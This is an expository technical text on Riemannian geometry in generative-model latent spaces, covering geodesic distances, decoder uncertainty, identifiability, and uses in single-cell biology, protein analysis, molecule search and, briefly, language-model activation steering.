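Rotating the linear model's latent axes does no harm here because a fixed rotation preserves all distances. A neural decoder can compensate for far more complicated distortions of the latent space. *Differential geometry for generative modeling* (Hauberg, 2025) shows the latent maps of two VAEs trained on the same protein family, the beta-lactamases, from different random starting weights. The maps resemble each other but differ enough that a biologist might draw different hypotheses from them.

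### Measuring distance through the decoder

The two latent spaces in the rotation example decode to the same images. Distances measured between decoded images therefore do not depend on the choice of latent coordinates. For a small latent step Δ,

‖f(z + Δ) − f(z)‖² ≈ Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ

where f is the decoder's mean and the Jacobian J contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate (not, as in the Laplace approximation, with respect to the weights). The matrix JᵀJ is the pull-back metric. Suppose an image has three pixels, and that z₁ changes two of them at a rate of 1 while z₂ changes the third at a rate of 3. Then JᵀJ has 2 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 along z₁ has length 0.14, and the same step along z₂ has length 0.30.

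Adding up the small steps along a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1 and γ̇ as its velocity, gives the path's length:

length(γ) = ∫ √(γ̇ᵀ JᵀJ γ̇) dt

A geodesic is a shortest path between two points, and its length is the distance between them. This distance differs from the direct pixel distance between the corresponding images. If a thin vertical pen stroke moves sideways by two pixels or by ten, it no longer overlaps its old position, so the direct distance is the same in both cases. A path through all the intermediate positions is five times as long for the ten-pixel move.

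To find a geodesic numerically, one usually describes the path by a smooth curve with a few adjustable parameters, places T + 1 points along it, and minimises the energy

Σ ‖f(γₜ₊₁) − f(γₜ)‖²

Length alone would be a poor target because it does not change when the points bunch together. Steps of lengths 5 and 5 have the same total length as steps of 1 and 9, but an energy of 50 rather than 82, so minimising the energy also spaces the points evenly. Every distance requires its own optimisation, so computing all the distances between 1,000 images takes about 500,000 optimisations.

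#### When the distances are identifiable

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, proved that geodesic distances are identifiable, meaning that any two models with the same p(x) agree on them. They assume that:

- the latent space is compact, which in practice means closed and bounded;
- the decoder is smooth and injective, so it never maps two latent points to the same image;
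- the Jacobian has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the image;
- all the decoders in question have the same set of possible outputs.

The proof matches each point in one latent space with the point in the other that decodes to the same image. Exactly one such point exists because both decoders are injective and cover the same images. A path and its counterpart therefore decode to the same sequence of images, so they have the same length. The same argument applies to angles and volumes. Straight-line latent distances, however, are identifiable only if the surface of decoded images has no curvature, for the same reason that no flat map of the Earth can show all distances correctly.

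A standard VAE does not guarantee an injective decoder. The figure-8 curve of Yacoby and colleagues violates injectivity where it crosses itself, because different latent points decode to the same output. Normalizing flows and diffusion models satisfy the injectivity assumption.

The last assumption is restrictive because it requires the decoders to agree even where there are no data. Two decoders trained on the same finite set may reproduce every training image equally well and still generate different images in the gap between two clusters. Their shortest paths across the gap would then have different lengths.

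The distances also depend on the measure used to compare observations. Recording a quantity in grams instead of kilograms multiplies its differences by 1,000, and pixel differences are only one of many ways to compare images. Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with natural units and that an explicit choice makes an analysis more transparent. But even an identifiable distance, on which all equivalent models agree, can be misleading if the shortest paths cross a region without data.

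### Why shortest paths cut through holes

Suppose the encoded data form a ring of radius 1 with nothing inside, and moving along the ring changes the image at a rate of 1 per unit of latent distance. Two opposite points are then π, or about 3.14, apart along the ring. If the decoder interpolates evenly across the hole, the straight path between them has a length of only 2, even though it crosses a region with no real data.

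Hauberg analysed this problem for decoders fitted by regression, assuming known latent points and unlimited noise-free data. Under these assumptions, the estimated metric is correct near the data. Elsewhere it depends on how the decoder extrapolates, and he compared several cases.

With a Gaussian kernel, the decoder returns to the average image in regions far from the data, so moving through them adds no length to a path. Hauberg calls these regions "teleports", and in his example the shortest paths veered away from the data to pass through them. Adding a linear part to the kernel makes the decoder extrapolate linearly, so the empty region is flat and paths cross it almost straight. Smooth neural networks behave similarly.

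More data cannot help, because all of it falls on the ring. A decoder whose output changed very quickly inside the hole would keep paths out, but ordinary regularisation favours functions with small derivatives, and training a network to have large derivatives where it has no data would make the fit unstable. Hauberg concludes that without an estimate of uncertainty one must give up either the correct geometry or stable learning.

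### Letting uncertainty add length

With a distribution over decoders, a path can be long even if the average decoder hardly changes along it. Suppose that a pixel's brightness, as a function of one latent coordinate, has a slope of −1, 0 or 1 in three equally plausible decoders. The average decoder has a slope of 0, so a path through this region adds no length. But the average squared slope is 2/3, because

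average of slope² = (average slope)² + variance of the slope

The same holds for the whole Jacobian. Write J as its average J̄ plus a random deviation. Expanding JᵀJ gives the product of the averages, the product of the deviations, and two cross terms, which vanish on average. This leaves the expected metric:

E[JᵀJ] = J̄ᵀJ̄ + Σᵢ cov(Jᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the row of J for pixel i. The second term adds length wherever plausible decoders disagree about how the image changes. *Metrics for Probabilistic Geometries* (2014) introduced this metric for Gaussian process decoders, whose derivatives also follow a Gaussian distribution, so that both terms have a formula.

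For a Gaussian kernel with variance s² and length scale ℓ, the covariance term is close to zero near dense data. Far from the data, it adds s²/ℓ² per pixel to the squared length of a unit step in any direction. After averaging over pixels, this lengthens the straight path across the ring from 2 to 2√(1 + s²/ℓ²), if the uncertainty has its full value throughout the hole. With s = 1 and ℓ = 1, the length is 2.83, still shorter than the 3.14 around the ring. With s = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, it is 4.47, and the shortest path follows the data. The uncertainty must therefore be large enough to make the straight path longer than the path around the ring, but it doesn't have to be exactly right. Hauberg notes that densely sampled data often lead to a short fitted length scale, which helps, but that sparse data don't guarantee one.

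Using the expected metric involves two approximations, the first of which is replacing a random metric with its average. In Hauberg's analysis, the metric's variance shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of pixels, so the average is accurate for large images. This assumes the pixels are independent given the latent points, as they are in the standard Gaussian process model. Neural decoders whose outputs differ across whole images violate this assumption, so having many pixels improves the approximation less for them.

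The other approximation is that the paths minimise expected energy, which does not generally minimise expected length. The average squared speed equals the squared average speed plus the variance of the speed, so minimising the energy also avoids paths whose length is uncertain. Hauberg found this disappointing in one sense, but it is hardly a drawback if the aim is to stay near the data.

#### The circle experiment

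To test the analysis, Hauberg sampled 200 points on a closed curve embedded in 1,000 dimensions, whose first two coordinates trace a unit circle. He added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate, which places a typical point about 3.2 from the curve. He used the first two coordinates of the noisy data as the same latent points for every decoder. The true shortest paths are arcs of the circle.

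He compared the paths using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. He also calculated the correlation between the lengths of the true and estimated paths over random pairs of points.

| Decoder | Correlation of lengths | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Kernel regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.843 | 5.44 |
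| Kernel regression, Gaussian plus linear kernel | 0.893 | 3.47 |
| Autoencoder | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with an ordinary variance network | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE with a radial basis precision network | 0.983 | 0.79 |

The Gaussian process and the VAE with radial basis precision, whose variance is designed to grow away from the data, came far closer to the true arcs than the other decoders. An ordinary variance network made no difference because it interpolates smoothly across the hole.

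The Hausdorff distances are puzzlingly large. A straight line between two points on a unit circle is at most 1 from the shorter arc, and 0.36 on average for random pairs. The autoencoder's paths were almost straight, so a value of 2.83 cannot be in units of the circle's radius, and only the ratios between the rows are informative.

Correlation with the true lengths is a poor test of whether a path follows the data. The plain VAE's lengths still had a correlation of 0.975 with the true ones, which surprised Hauberg, but paths that cut straight across the circle can reach about that value. Two points separated by an angle θ are θ apart along a unit circle and 2 sin(θ/2) apart in a straight line, and over random pairs these two distances have a correlation of 0.98. Hauberg also measured the true arcs under each model's own metric instead of a common one, which makes the correlations hard to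 compare between models.

The experiment isolates the effect of uncertainty well because all the decoders use the same latent points and the VAEs share a mean network. The task is easier than usual, though, because a real VAE has to learn its latent points from the data. The experiment also uses a single ring, so it does not show how the methods behave with complicated data.

### The metric from the decoder's variance

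A standard VAE has no distribution over decoders, so the metric for neural networks came from the decoder's noise. Arvanitidis and colleagues wrote the decoder as

x = μ(z) + σ(z) · ε

with one Gaussian random number per pixel in ε. If ε stays fixed while z moves, the image changes smoothly, and averaging the squared changes over ε gives

E[JᵀJ] = Jμᵀ Jμ + Jσᵀ Jσ

where Jμ and Jσ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation. A real VAE draws new noise for every image, so its samples do not change smoothly with z, and Hauberg questions whether a metric based on their derivatives is valid. He prefers to read the formula as the pull-back metric of a decoder without randomness that outputs the mean image and the standard deviations side by side. A small step then has length because it changes the mean, the stated noise, or both.

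This metric depends on how fast σ changes, not on how large it is. If a decoder has the same σ everywhere, the second term is zero and the shortest paths still cut through holes. With the radial basis precision network, σ rises steeply around the data and then levels off. In the earlier example with one centre, it climbs from 0.1 to 10. A path that leaves the data and comes back must cross this slope twice, which adds at least 2 × 9.9 = 19.8 to its length, averaged over pixels. On the same scale, two MNIST digits are typically about 0.36 apart. Arvanitidis and colleagues describe the result as a wall around the data.

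Beyond the wall, σ hardly changes, so the variance adds almost no length there. In a Gaussian process, by contrast, every further step away from the data adds length. The wall's height depends on the user's choice of ζ. Raising ζ from 0.01 to 1 lowers the upper level of σ from 10 to about 1 and reduces the wall's height by a factor of about 11.

They tested the distances by clustering MNIST digits. For each of three sets of digits, they trained a VAE on 1,000 images per digit, split these images into ten subsets, and grouped each subset with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The table gives the F-measure, which is 100% when the clusters match the digits perfectly.

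| Digits | Straight-line distances | Geodesic distances |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| 5, 6, 9 | 64.9% | 81.1% |

The improvement is large because the VAE's prior pulls all the encoded images into one round cloud, where straight-line distances are a poor guide to the boundaries between digits. The variance network has its centres at clusters of encoded images, so the metric lengthens paths where the cloud is thin. Much of the gain may therefore come from detecting where the data are sparse, and it does not show that individual path lengths are accurate. In another test, random walks under the metric stayed near the training data, while ordinary random walks drifted away.

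### Fisher–Rao distances

The formula with μ and σ applies only to decoders that resemble a Gaussian. Many VAEs have other outputs, such as probabilities for black-and-white pixels or directions for the limbs of a skeleton. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, measure a step by how much the decoder's distribution changes, whatever its type:

squared length of a small step = KL(p(x|z) ‖ p(x|z + Δ))

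For small steps, this divergence equals half the squared length under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. To find a geodesic, one minimises the sum of the divergences between neighbouring points along a path. The method works with any decoder whose divergence has a usable gradient, and the divergence can be estimated by sampling if it has no formula.

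#### How much uncertainty it takes

Under this metric, the effect of uncertainty is not as simple as adding length. For a Gaussian pixel, the squared Fisher–Rao length of a small step is

(change in μ)²/σ² + 2 (change in σ)²/σ²

so a large σ makes changes in the mean *shorter*. What keeps paths out of a hole is the cost of getting σ up and down again, which is √2 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two levels, each way.

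Suppose two digits differ by 0.36 per pixel, the path through the data is 1.57 times as long as the direct path, and σ is 0.1 on the data. The Fisher–Rao length of the path through the data is then 5.6 per pixel. A path through the hole raises σ, changes the mean, and then lowers σ again.

| σ in the hole | Length through the hole |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 |

When σ is three times as high in the hole as on the data, the path through the hole is still shorter than the path through the data. Removing this shortcut requires σ to be about six times as high. Under the metric based on Jμ and Jσ, three times would be enough, since the lengths would be 0.76 through the hole and 0.56 through the data.

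Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore make the decoder's output very uncertain away from the data, by blending it into a preset distribution as the distance to the nearest cluster of encoded images grows. In a test on MNIST images of the digit 1, they trained VAEs with and without this correction. The shortest paths followed the data only in the corrected VAEs, where the Fisher–Rao metric did about as well as the older one.

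On data arranged in a circle, the method recovered the circular structure for decoders with Gaussian, beta, Dirichlet and exponential outputs. With binary outputs, some paths failed to converge. Arvanitidis and colleagues suspect that the preset distribution, with a probability of 0.5 for each output, was not uncertain enough. The Fisher–Rao distances support this explanation. The path from a probability of 0 to 1 has length π, and 0.5 lies halfway along it. Passing through the uncertain region therefore adds length only for outputs that are the same at both ends, because outputs that change from 0 to 1 have to pass through 0.5 anyway.

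They also modelled recordings of a person walking. Poses along the shortest path looked plausible, whereas the straight line in latent space passed through regions without data and produced an implausible motion. They say the largest practical hurdle is that the method "only works well for decoders with well-calibrated uncertainties". By this they mean that uncertainty is high wherever training data are scarce, which is a weaker requirement than the correct coverage that calibration usually implies. Their preset distribution meets this requirement by design, but the user has to choose it.

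### Geodesics from an ensemble

An ensemble of decoders can supply the disagreement that a single VAE lacks. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* treats the trained decoders as samples from the weight posterior and minimises the energy averaged over them. Between two neighbouring points on the path, let the decoded images be x₁ and x₂, with covariances Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ across the ensemble and a cross-covariance Σ₁₂ between them. The average squared step is then

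‖difference of the average images‖² + tr(Σ₁₁ + Σ₂₂) − 2 tr(Σ₁₂)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, one per pixel. The last term is negative when a decoder that makes a pixel too bright at one point also makes it too bright at the next. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg removed the last term to make up for the ensemble's suspected underestimate of uncertainty. In practice they decode neighbouring points with two decoders drawn independently from the ensemble.

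They also point out that in a Gaussian process the cross-covariance disappears when two points are far apart. But points on a finely divided path are close together, so their cross-covariance is nearly as large as their variances. Suppose the decoders' predictions for a pixel have a variance of 0.01 at both points, and the errors at the two points have a correlation of 0.99. The full formula adds 2 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.0002 to the squared step. Without the cross-covariance term, it adds 0.02, which is 100 times as much.

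The change also makes the result depend on how finely one divides the path. With T steps, the part of the energy that comes from the average images shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the part that comes from disagreement grows in proportion to T, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the relative weight of the disagreement. The modified energy no longer approximates the length of a path under any fixed metric. It works more like a penalty on each point in an uncertain region, and the user also has to choose the strength of that penalty.

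#### The retraining test

The method was evaluated by training the models 30 times from different random seeds and computing the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. The coefficient of variation for each pair is the standard deviation of its 30 distances divided by their average. A method that is robust to retraining has low values.

The ensemble had lower coefficients than the radial basis method in all four comparisons. Three comparisons used two latent dimensions, with t-statistics between −15 and −17. Their datasets were a subset of three MNIST digits, all of MNIST, and all of Fashion-MNIST. The fourth used 50 latent dimensions on MNIST and had a t-statistic of −6.5. This last result is useful because the earlier heuristics tend to fail in more than a handful of dimensions.

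Syrota and colleagues later used the same test to compare geodesic distances with straight-line ones, using ensembles of eight decoders. Geodesic distances varied less between runs, both for an injective decoder on three MNIST digits (t = −8.6) and for an ordinary VAE with 64 latent dimensions on CelebA (t = −22.3). The CelebA decoder is not guaranteed to be injective, so the advantage does not seem to require that every assumption of the theorem holds. The faces along the geodesics looked much like those along straight lines, even though the distances differed.

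The test measures stability, which is the practical side of identifiability, but not whether the distances are right. The direct pixel distance between two test images has a coefficient of variation of zero because it does not involve the model. Adding the same constant to every distance also lowers the coefficient without making the distances more accurate. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, adding 10 halves the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1. Removing the cross-covariances adds a positive amount to every step, which could explain part of the ensemble's advantage if the reported distances include that amount. A comparison with known true paths, like the one on Hauberg's circle, would show whether the distances are right, but neither study made one.

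### Learning the data manifold directly

Hartwig, Sassen and colleagues (2025), in *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds*, argue that uncertainty is a detour. To make the decoder uncertain away from the data, the radial basis and Fisher–Rao methods must first estimate where the encoded data lie. They then turn this estimate into a metric on the whole latent space, and the shortest paths can still leave the data. Hartwig and colleagues instead learn where the data lie and require the path to stay there:

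1. Encode the training data.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each encoded point, and train a network Π to recover the original point.
3. Use z − Π(z) to measure how far a latent point z lies from the data.
4. Find the sequence of points between two endpoints that minimises the energy while keeping z − Π(z) close to zero.

The energy can use straight-line latent distances, distances between decoded outputs, or divergences between decoder distributions. How to represent where the data lie and how to measure length are therefore separate choices, whereas the expected metric combines them.

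The best possible Π returns a weighted average of the encoded points near its input. On a ring of radius 1 with σ = 0.1, this averaging pulls a point on the ring inwards by about 0.005. At the end of an open curve, the pull is about 0.08 because all the neighbours lie on one side. The error grows with σ² in the interior of the data and with σ at the edges. A smaller σ reduces the error near the data, but it leaves few training points further out, which makes the network less reliable there.

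On a torus, where the true shortest paths can be computed, the paths from the learned Π were close to them. With motion capture data from about 52,000 video frames and ten latent dimensions, straight lines in latent space made the shoulders and hips contract unnaturally and the limbs pass through each other. Paths that stayed on the learned manifold and used distances between decoded poses looked realistic. The evidence for real data is visual, and the experiments go up to 84 latent dimensions.

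They also compared their method with the two older ones on an artificial data set with a low-dimensional latent space. Learning Π took about 12 minutes, and finding the shortest paths then took between 4 seconds and a minute, depending on the distance used. The Fisher–Rao method took 5 seconds to prepare and 10 seconds to run, but its path left the data and the optimisation did not converge. The radial basis method took 21 seconds to prepare and 45 seconds to run. In this comparison the new method was more reliable and the older ones were faster to prepare, but the test covers a single toy problem, and tuning might have improved the older methods.

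The new method still depends on extrapolation. Π is a neural network trained on points within a few σ of the data, so its output in the middle of a wide hole is unconstrained, as is an ordinary decoder's variance. Even the exact weighted average can mislead. At the centre of a symmetric ring, the average is the centre itself, so z − Π(z) is zero, as if the centre belonged to the data. Hartwig and colleagues reduce the risk by starting the optimisation from a path that stays at one endpoint and then jumps to the other. This keeps the starting points on or near the data, whereas a straight line would run through the hole.

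| Approach | What it needs | What the user sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected metric of a Gaussian process | A Gaussian process decoder that fits the data | The type of kernel | Hard to apply to detailed images |
| Metric from decoder variance | A Gaussian decoder whose variance grows away from the data | The upper limit and spread of the variance | Works poorly beyond a few latent dimensions |
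| Fisher–Rao metric | Any decoder whose divergence has a gradient | The preset distribution far from the data | Moderate uncertainty can leave shortcuts |
| Ensemble geodesics | Several decoders with a shared encoder | The number of decoders and of steps along the path | Understates uncertainty, and the correction depends on the step size |
| Learned manifold | Any autoencoder, plus a separate network Π | The noise level σ | No measure of uncertainty about the decoder |

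The approaches also treat separate clusters differently. If two groups of proteins have no intermediates, no continuous path on the data manifold connects them. The learned-manifold method can only jump the gap between two successive points of its path. The length of that jump depends on the chosen distance between points and does not reflect the lack of evidence about the region between them. An uncertainty-based metric gives a continuous path through the gap and makes it longer where the decoder is less certain. The added length again depends on the kernel, the preset variance or the disagreement among the decoders.

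## Scientific and engineering uses of latent representations

Keeping a path on the data manifold only requires uncertainty to increase away from the data. In some scientific uses, the size of the uncertainty also matters because people act on a number calculated from it, such as the expected share of errors in a list of genes.

### Comparing gene activity between groups of cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The counts are noisy, partly because the measurement misses many molecules. *Deep Generative Modeling for Single-cell Transcriptomics* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) introduced scVI, a VAE that accounts for this noise. Its latent variable z describes the state of a cell, and its decoder computes an expression level h for each gene. A gene's mean count is h times a factor for the cell's size and sequencing depth.

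To find genes that differ in activity between two groups of cells, A and B, one proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a cell from each group and draw a z for each from q(z|x).
2. Decode both draws and compute r = log₂ h_A − log₂ h_B for every gene.
3. Repeat many times, and take the share of draws in which |r| exceeds a threshold δ as the probability that the gene differs.

With δ = 0.5, a gene counts as different if it is at least 1.41 times as active in one group as in the other. *Probabilistic harmonization and annotation of single‐cell transcriptomics data with deep generative models* describes an earlier scVI test based only on which cell had the higher expression, so a tiny difference could count as decisive.

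A posterior that is too narrow pushes these probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose the correct distribution of r for a gene has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.4. The probability that the gene differs is 0.69. If the estimated standard deviation is half as large, the probability rises to 0.84. For a gene with mean 0.3, the same error lowers it from 0.33 to 0.16.

The probabilities also determine how many genes go on the list. *Differential Expression*, a user guide for scvi-tools, the software that contains scVI, describes the procedure. The program ranks the genes by probability and estimates the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong entries, as the average of 1 − p over the listed genes. It then takes the longest list whose estimated rate stays below a target. For genes with probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the estimated rate is 4.5% for the first four and 9.6%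 for all five, so a 5% target admits four. If a model gives 100 genes a probability of 0.97 each, the estimated number of errors is three, but if only 80% of such genes really differ, the list contains 20 errors.

Researchers rely on these rates. *Catestatin ameliorates tauopathy and amyloidogenesis via adrenergic inhibition*, a study of protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease, used scVI's 5% threshold as one criterion for selecting genes.

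#### Measured error rates

In *Deep Generative Models for Detecting Differential Expression in Single Cells*, Boyeau, Lopez and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 simulated cells of two types. They compared a factorised Gaussian posterior and a normalizing flow against three standard statistical tools.

| Method | Squared error of r, 10 cells per type | Listed genes with a true difference below δ | Average precision of the ranking |
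|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 0.156 | 20.6% | 0.88 |
| edgeR | 0.170 | 4.2% | 0.88 |
| DESeq2 | 0.151 | 0.03% | 0.89 |
| scVI, factorised Gaussian | 0.029 | 1.3% | 1.00 |
| scVI, normalizing flow | 0.025 | 0.8% | 1.00 |

scVI estimates r much better than the other tools because it learns from all 8,000 cells, while they use only the cells being compared. The error rates for MAST and edgeR are less informative because those tools did not test for differences above δ. DESeq2 did, and its very low error rate comes from a conservative rule that misses more genes.

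Boyeau and colleagues also checked the coverage of the intervals for r at stated levels of 10% to 40%, but not at the 95% level that people usually report. The typical gap between stated and actual coverage was about 5.6 percentage points with the factorised Gaussian and 4.4 with the flow. The flow's advantage probably came from a better decoder. It did not come from widening intervals that a factorised posterior makes too narrow, because the flow's intervals were often shorter.

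When they compared random groups of real B cells, where no gene should differ, the flow version wrongly listed an average of one gene out of 3,346 as differentially expressed. In *An Empirical Bayes Method for Differential Expression Analysis of Single Cells* (2022; journal version 2023), Boyeau, Regier and colleagues turned the approach into lvm-DE, a general procedure that controls the false discovery rate for any fitted generative model of this kind. Applied to scVI and scSphere, lvm-DE outperformed existing methods at estimating differences in expression and finding differentially expressed genes.

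Measuring more cells does not remove every uncertainty. *Scalable, fast and accurate differential gene expression testing from millions of cells* points out that cells from one patient are statistically dependent, and proposes a Bayesian test that treats patients as the independent units. Ten thousand cells from two patients can determine the average activity in those patients very precisely, but they provide little information about how much patients differ.

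### Why decisions need a different posterior

Lopez, Boyeau and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, asked whether a model trained with the ELBO could support such decisions. They simulated 10,000 cells of five types with 100 genes, so that they knew the actual false discovery rate of every list. They then trained scVI's model with the ELBO, the importance-weighted objective of the IWAE, wake-wake and the χ-VAE. The last two train the encoder with divergences that penalise it for missing regions where the exact posterior has mass.

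| Training objective | Estimated log-likelihood, new data | Average error of the stated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | −380.4 | 5.78 |
| IWAE | −372.9 | 0.39 |
| Wake-wake | −372.8 | 0.51 |
| χ-VAE | −371.7 | 0.27 |

The errors must be on a scale larger than 0 to 1, presumably percentage points. If so, the error in the ELBO model's stated rate was larger than a typical target rate of 5%.

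Lopez and colleagues kept that model's decoder and replaced its encoder with annealed importance sampling, a slow method that gradually moves samples from the prior to the posterior. The error remained large, so much of it came from the decoder, which had been trained with the ELBO. The model's ranking was less affected than its stated rate, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.85, against more than 0.95 for the other models.

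The encoder's posterior is also a poor starting point for importance sampling, which reweights draws from q(z|x) to approximate the exact posterior. The factorised Gaussian in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.44, where the exact one is 1. About 5% of the exact posterior lies more than 2 from its centre, but the chance that any of 200 draws from q falls there is below one in a thousand, and reweighting cannot correct for a region with no draws. If q instead has a standard deviation of 2, about a third of the draws land in that region, and no weight exceeds 2.

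A wide q has a disadvantage during training, however. In their analysis of a linear model, wider posteriors made the bound on the likelihood more sensitive to the model's parameters and so biased their estimates more. Lopez and colleagues therefore recommend separate posteriors for training and for decisions:

1. Train models with several objectives and keep the one with the best score on held-out data.
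2. Freeze its decoder and fit several new approximate posteriors to it.
3. Draw from a mixture of these posteriors and reweight the draws.

On the simulated cells, a χ-VAE decoder with the mixture gave the most accurate false discovery rates of any combination. Lopez and colleagues estimated that the method increases computation by roughly a factor of three. In a small linear example, the first two steps took 53 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for a single VAE.

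Reweighting can also fail badly. In a test on MNIST, the models had to classify the digits 0 to 8 and reject any 9. Accuracy on the familiar digits was 95% to 97% when the encoder's draws were used directly, but about 60% when they were reweighted. The importance weights were too uneven, as a standard diagnostic had indicated. Wake-wake was also worse than the ELBO at rejecting the 9s, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.29 against 0.35, so no alternative objective is reliable in every case.

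In current versions of scvi-tools, lvm-DE is the default and importance weighting is a separate option. A user on the developers' forum reports that turning on importance weighting changed the results considerably (*Understanding `differential_expression()` and lvm-DE*).

### Training a flat latent space for cells

Biologists also use latent spaces to reconstruct how cells develop. Sequencing destroys a cell, so researchers have only snapshots of different cells at different times, and many algorithms connect them with straight lines in latent space. In an ordinary VAE, those lines need not follow the shortest paths under the decoder's metric. Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, changed the latent space instead of the paths. Their method, FlatVI, adds a penalty to the ELBO:

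λ · average of ‖M(z) − αI‖²

M(z) is the pull-back of the Fisher–Rao metric, I is the identity matrix, and training chooses the scale α. If M(z) equals αI everywhere, straight lines are shortest paths. For scVI's type of decoder,

M(z) = Σ (∇h)(∇h)ᵀ / (h + h²/θ)

where the sum runs over genes, h is a gene's mean count and θ controls how variable its counts are. The denominator is the variance of the count, so a change in a gene's mean matters less if the gene is noisy. With θ = 2, the variance is 1.5 at a mean of 1 and 60 at a mean of 10. A change of one count therefore adds 40 times as much to the squared length at the lower mean.

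Palma and colleagues hid intermediate time points and predicted them from earlier ones. The table shows the 2-Wasserstein distance between predicted and real cells, which measures how far one group would have to move to match the other.

| Data and where the distance is measured | Ordinary VAE | FlatVI |
|---|---|---|
| Human embryoid cells, latent space | 2.07 | 1.54 |
| Human embryoid cells, decoded genes | 43.36 | 41.99 |
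| Mouse cells during reprogramming, latent space | 2.07 | 1.64 |
| Mouse cells during reprogramming, decoded genes | 103.29 | 97.12 |

The latent distances fell by 26% and 21%, but the two models have different latent spaces, and distances shrink when a space is scaled down. The decoded distances, which are more comparable, fell by 3% and 6%. On developing pancreas cells, the straight-line algorithm found all six known end states with FlatVI and five with the ordinary VAE.

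FlatVI does not estimate what the decoder has failed to learn. Its penalty applies only at latent points that the encoder produces for training cells, so it does not constrain the metric in wide gaps between them. The method assumes that the cells cover the manifold densely and that a single shortest path connects any two of them. Palma and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for cyclic processes such as cell division. When cells form a ring, straight lines between them can pass through the hole in the middle, which is the problem described earlier.

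### Distances between proteins

In *Learning meaningful representations of protein sequences*, Detlefsen, Hauberg and Boomsma (2022) studied a VAE trained on beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down certain antibiotics. The structure of its latent map reflects the family's evolutionary tree, but straight-line distances on the map measure evolutionary distance poorly. Shortest-path distances through the decoder agreed better with the tree.

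The decoder's uncertainty matters because proteins from different branches may have no known intermediates. For each position in a protein, the decoder gives a probability to each of the 20 amino acids. If it is confident about the sequences in an empty region, it creates a shortcut, and distant relatives look like neighbours. The Fisher–Rao distance at one position is

2 arccos( Σ √(pₐqₐ) )

where p and q are the two distributions over amino acids a. Between two proteins that certainly have different amino acids there, the distance is π, or 3.14. Between certainty and complete uncertainty it is 2.69, so a path through a completely uncertain region has length 5.38. Unlike with black-and-white pixels, uncertainty therefore lengthens the path even at positions where the two proteins differ.

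Moderate uncertainty in the gap adds much less distance. If the decoder gives one amino acid a probability of 0.9 there, moving from certainty to that distribution and back adds only 1.29. The comparison with the evolutionary tree is not fully independent evidence, because biologists infer such trees from the same kind of sequence data. It supports the order of the distances more than their exact values.

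### Searching for molecules

Molecules are discrete, so an optimiser cannot improve them directly in small continuous steps. A VAE allows such steps by encoding known molecules as points z in a continuous latent space. A second model learns to predict a property, such as suitability as a drug, from z. The optimiser then searches for the z with the best predicted value, and the VAE decodes it into a molecule.

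The optimiser tends to leave the region covered by the decoder's training data because it searches for high predictions, which errors can produce. If 1,000 candidates far outside this region all have a true value of 0 and their predictions have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest prediction will be about 3.2. That is higher than the prediction for a molecule inside the region with a true and predicted value of 2. The decoder may then turn the chosen point into an invalid or unrealistic molecule.

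Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal (2021), in *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty*, use the disagreement among plausible decoders to guide the search through latent space. They measure this disagreement with the common entropy formula for epistemic uncertainty, which is hard to compute for a whole molecule. With 30 possible symbols, there are about 7 × 10⁷³ strings of length 50, so the method has to sample strings. Because a simple estimate varies greatly from sample to sample, they developed a more stable one that uses importance sampling.

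In its simplest form, a penalty changes the optimiser's target to

predicted property − λ · disagreement

Suppose the remote candidate has a prediction of 3.2 and a disagreement of 1.5, and the familiar one has 2 and 0.2. With λ = 1, the familiar molecule scores higher, 1.8 to 1.7. With λ = 0.5, the remote one scores higher, 2.45 to 1.9. If every disagreement were twice as large, halving λ would give the same choice. Tuning λ can therefore correct uncertainties that are all wrong by the same factor, but not a wrong ranking of the regions.

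Notin and colleagues tested uncertainty-guided search on digits, arithmetic expressions and molecules. The search gave a better trade-off between the optimized property and the validity of the results, and sometimes improved both. It does not address errors in the property model, which can be wrong about a molecule even when every decoder reproduces it reliably.

Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024) propose a score based on a single trained decoder's approximation of the data distribution in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*. The score improved the quality of solutions on five benchmark tasks. It needs less computation than sampling decoders, but it depends on how that one decoder behaves where it had no training data.

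### Steering language models

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The usual method averages the activations for examples with a trait, such as rudeness, and for examples without it, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two averages to the model's activations. This moves every activation in the same direction. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that activations lie on curved surfaces, so a straight step can push them into regions the model does not normally use.

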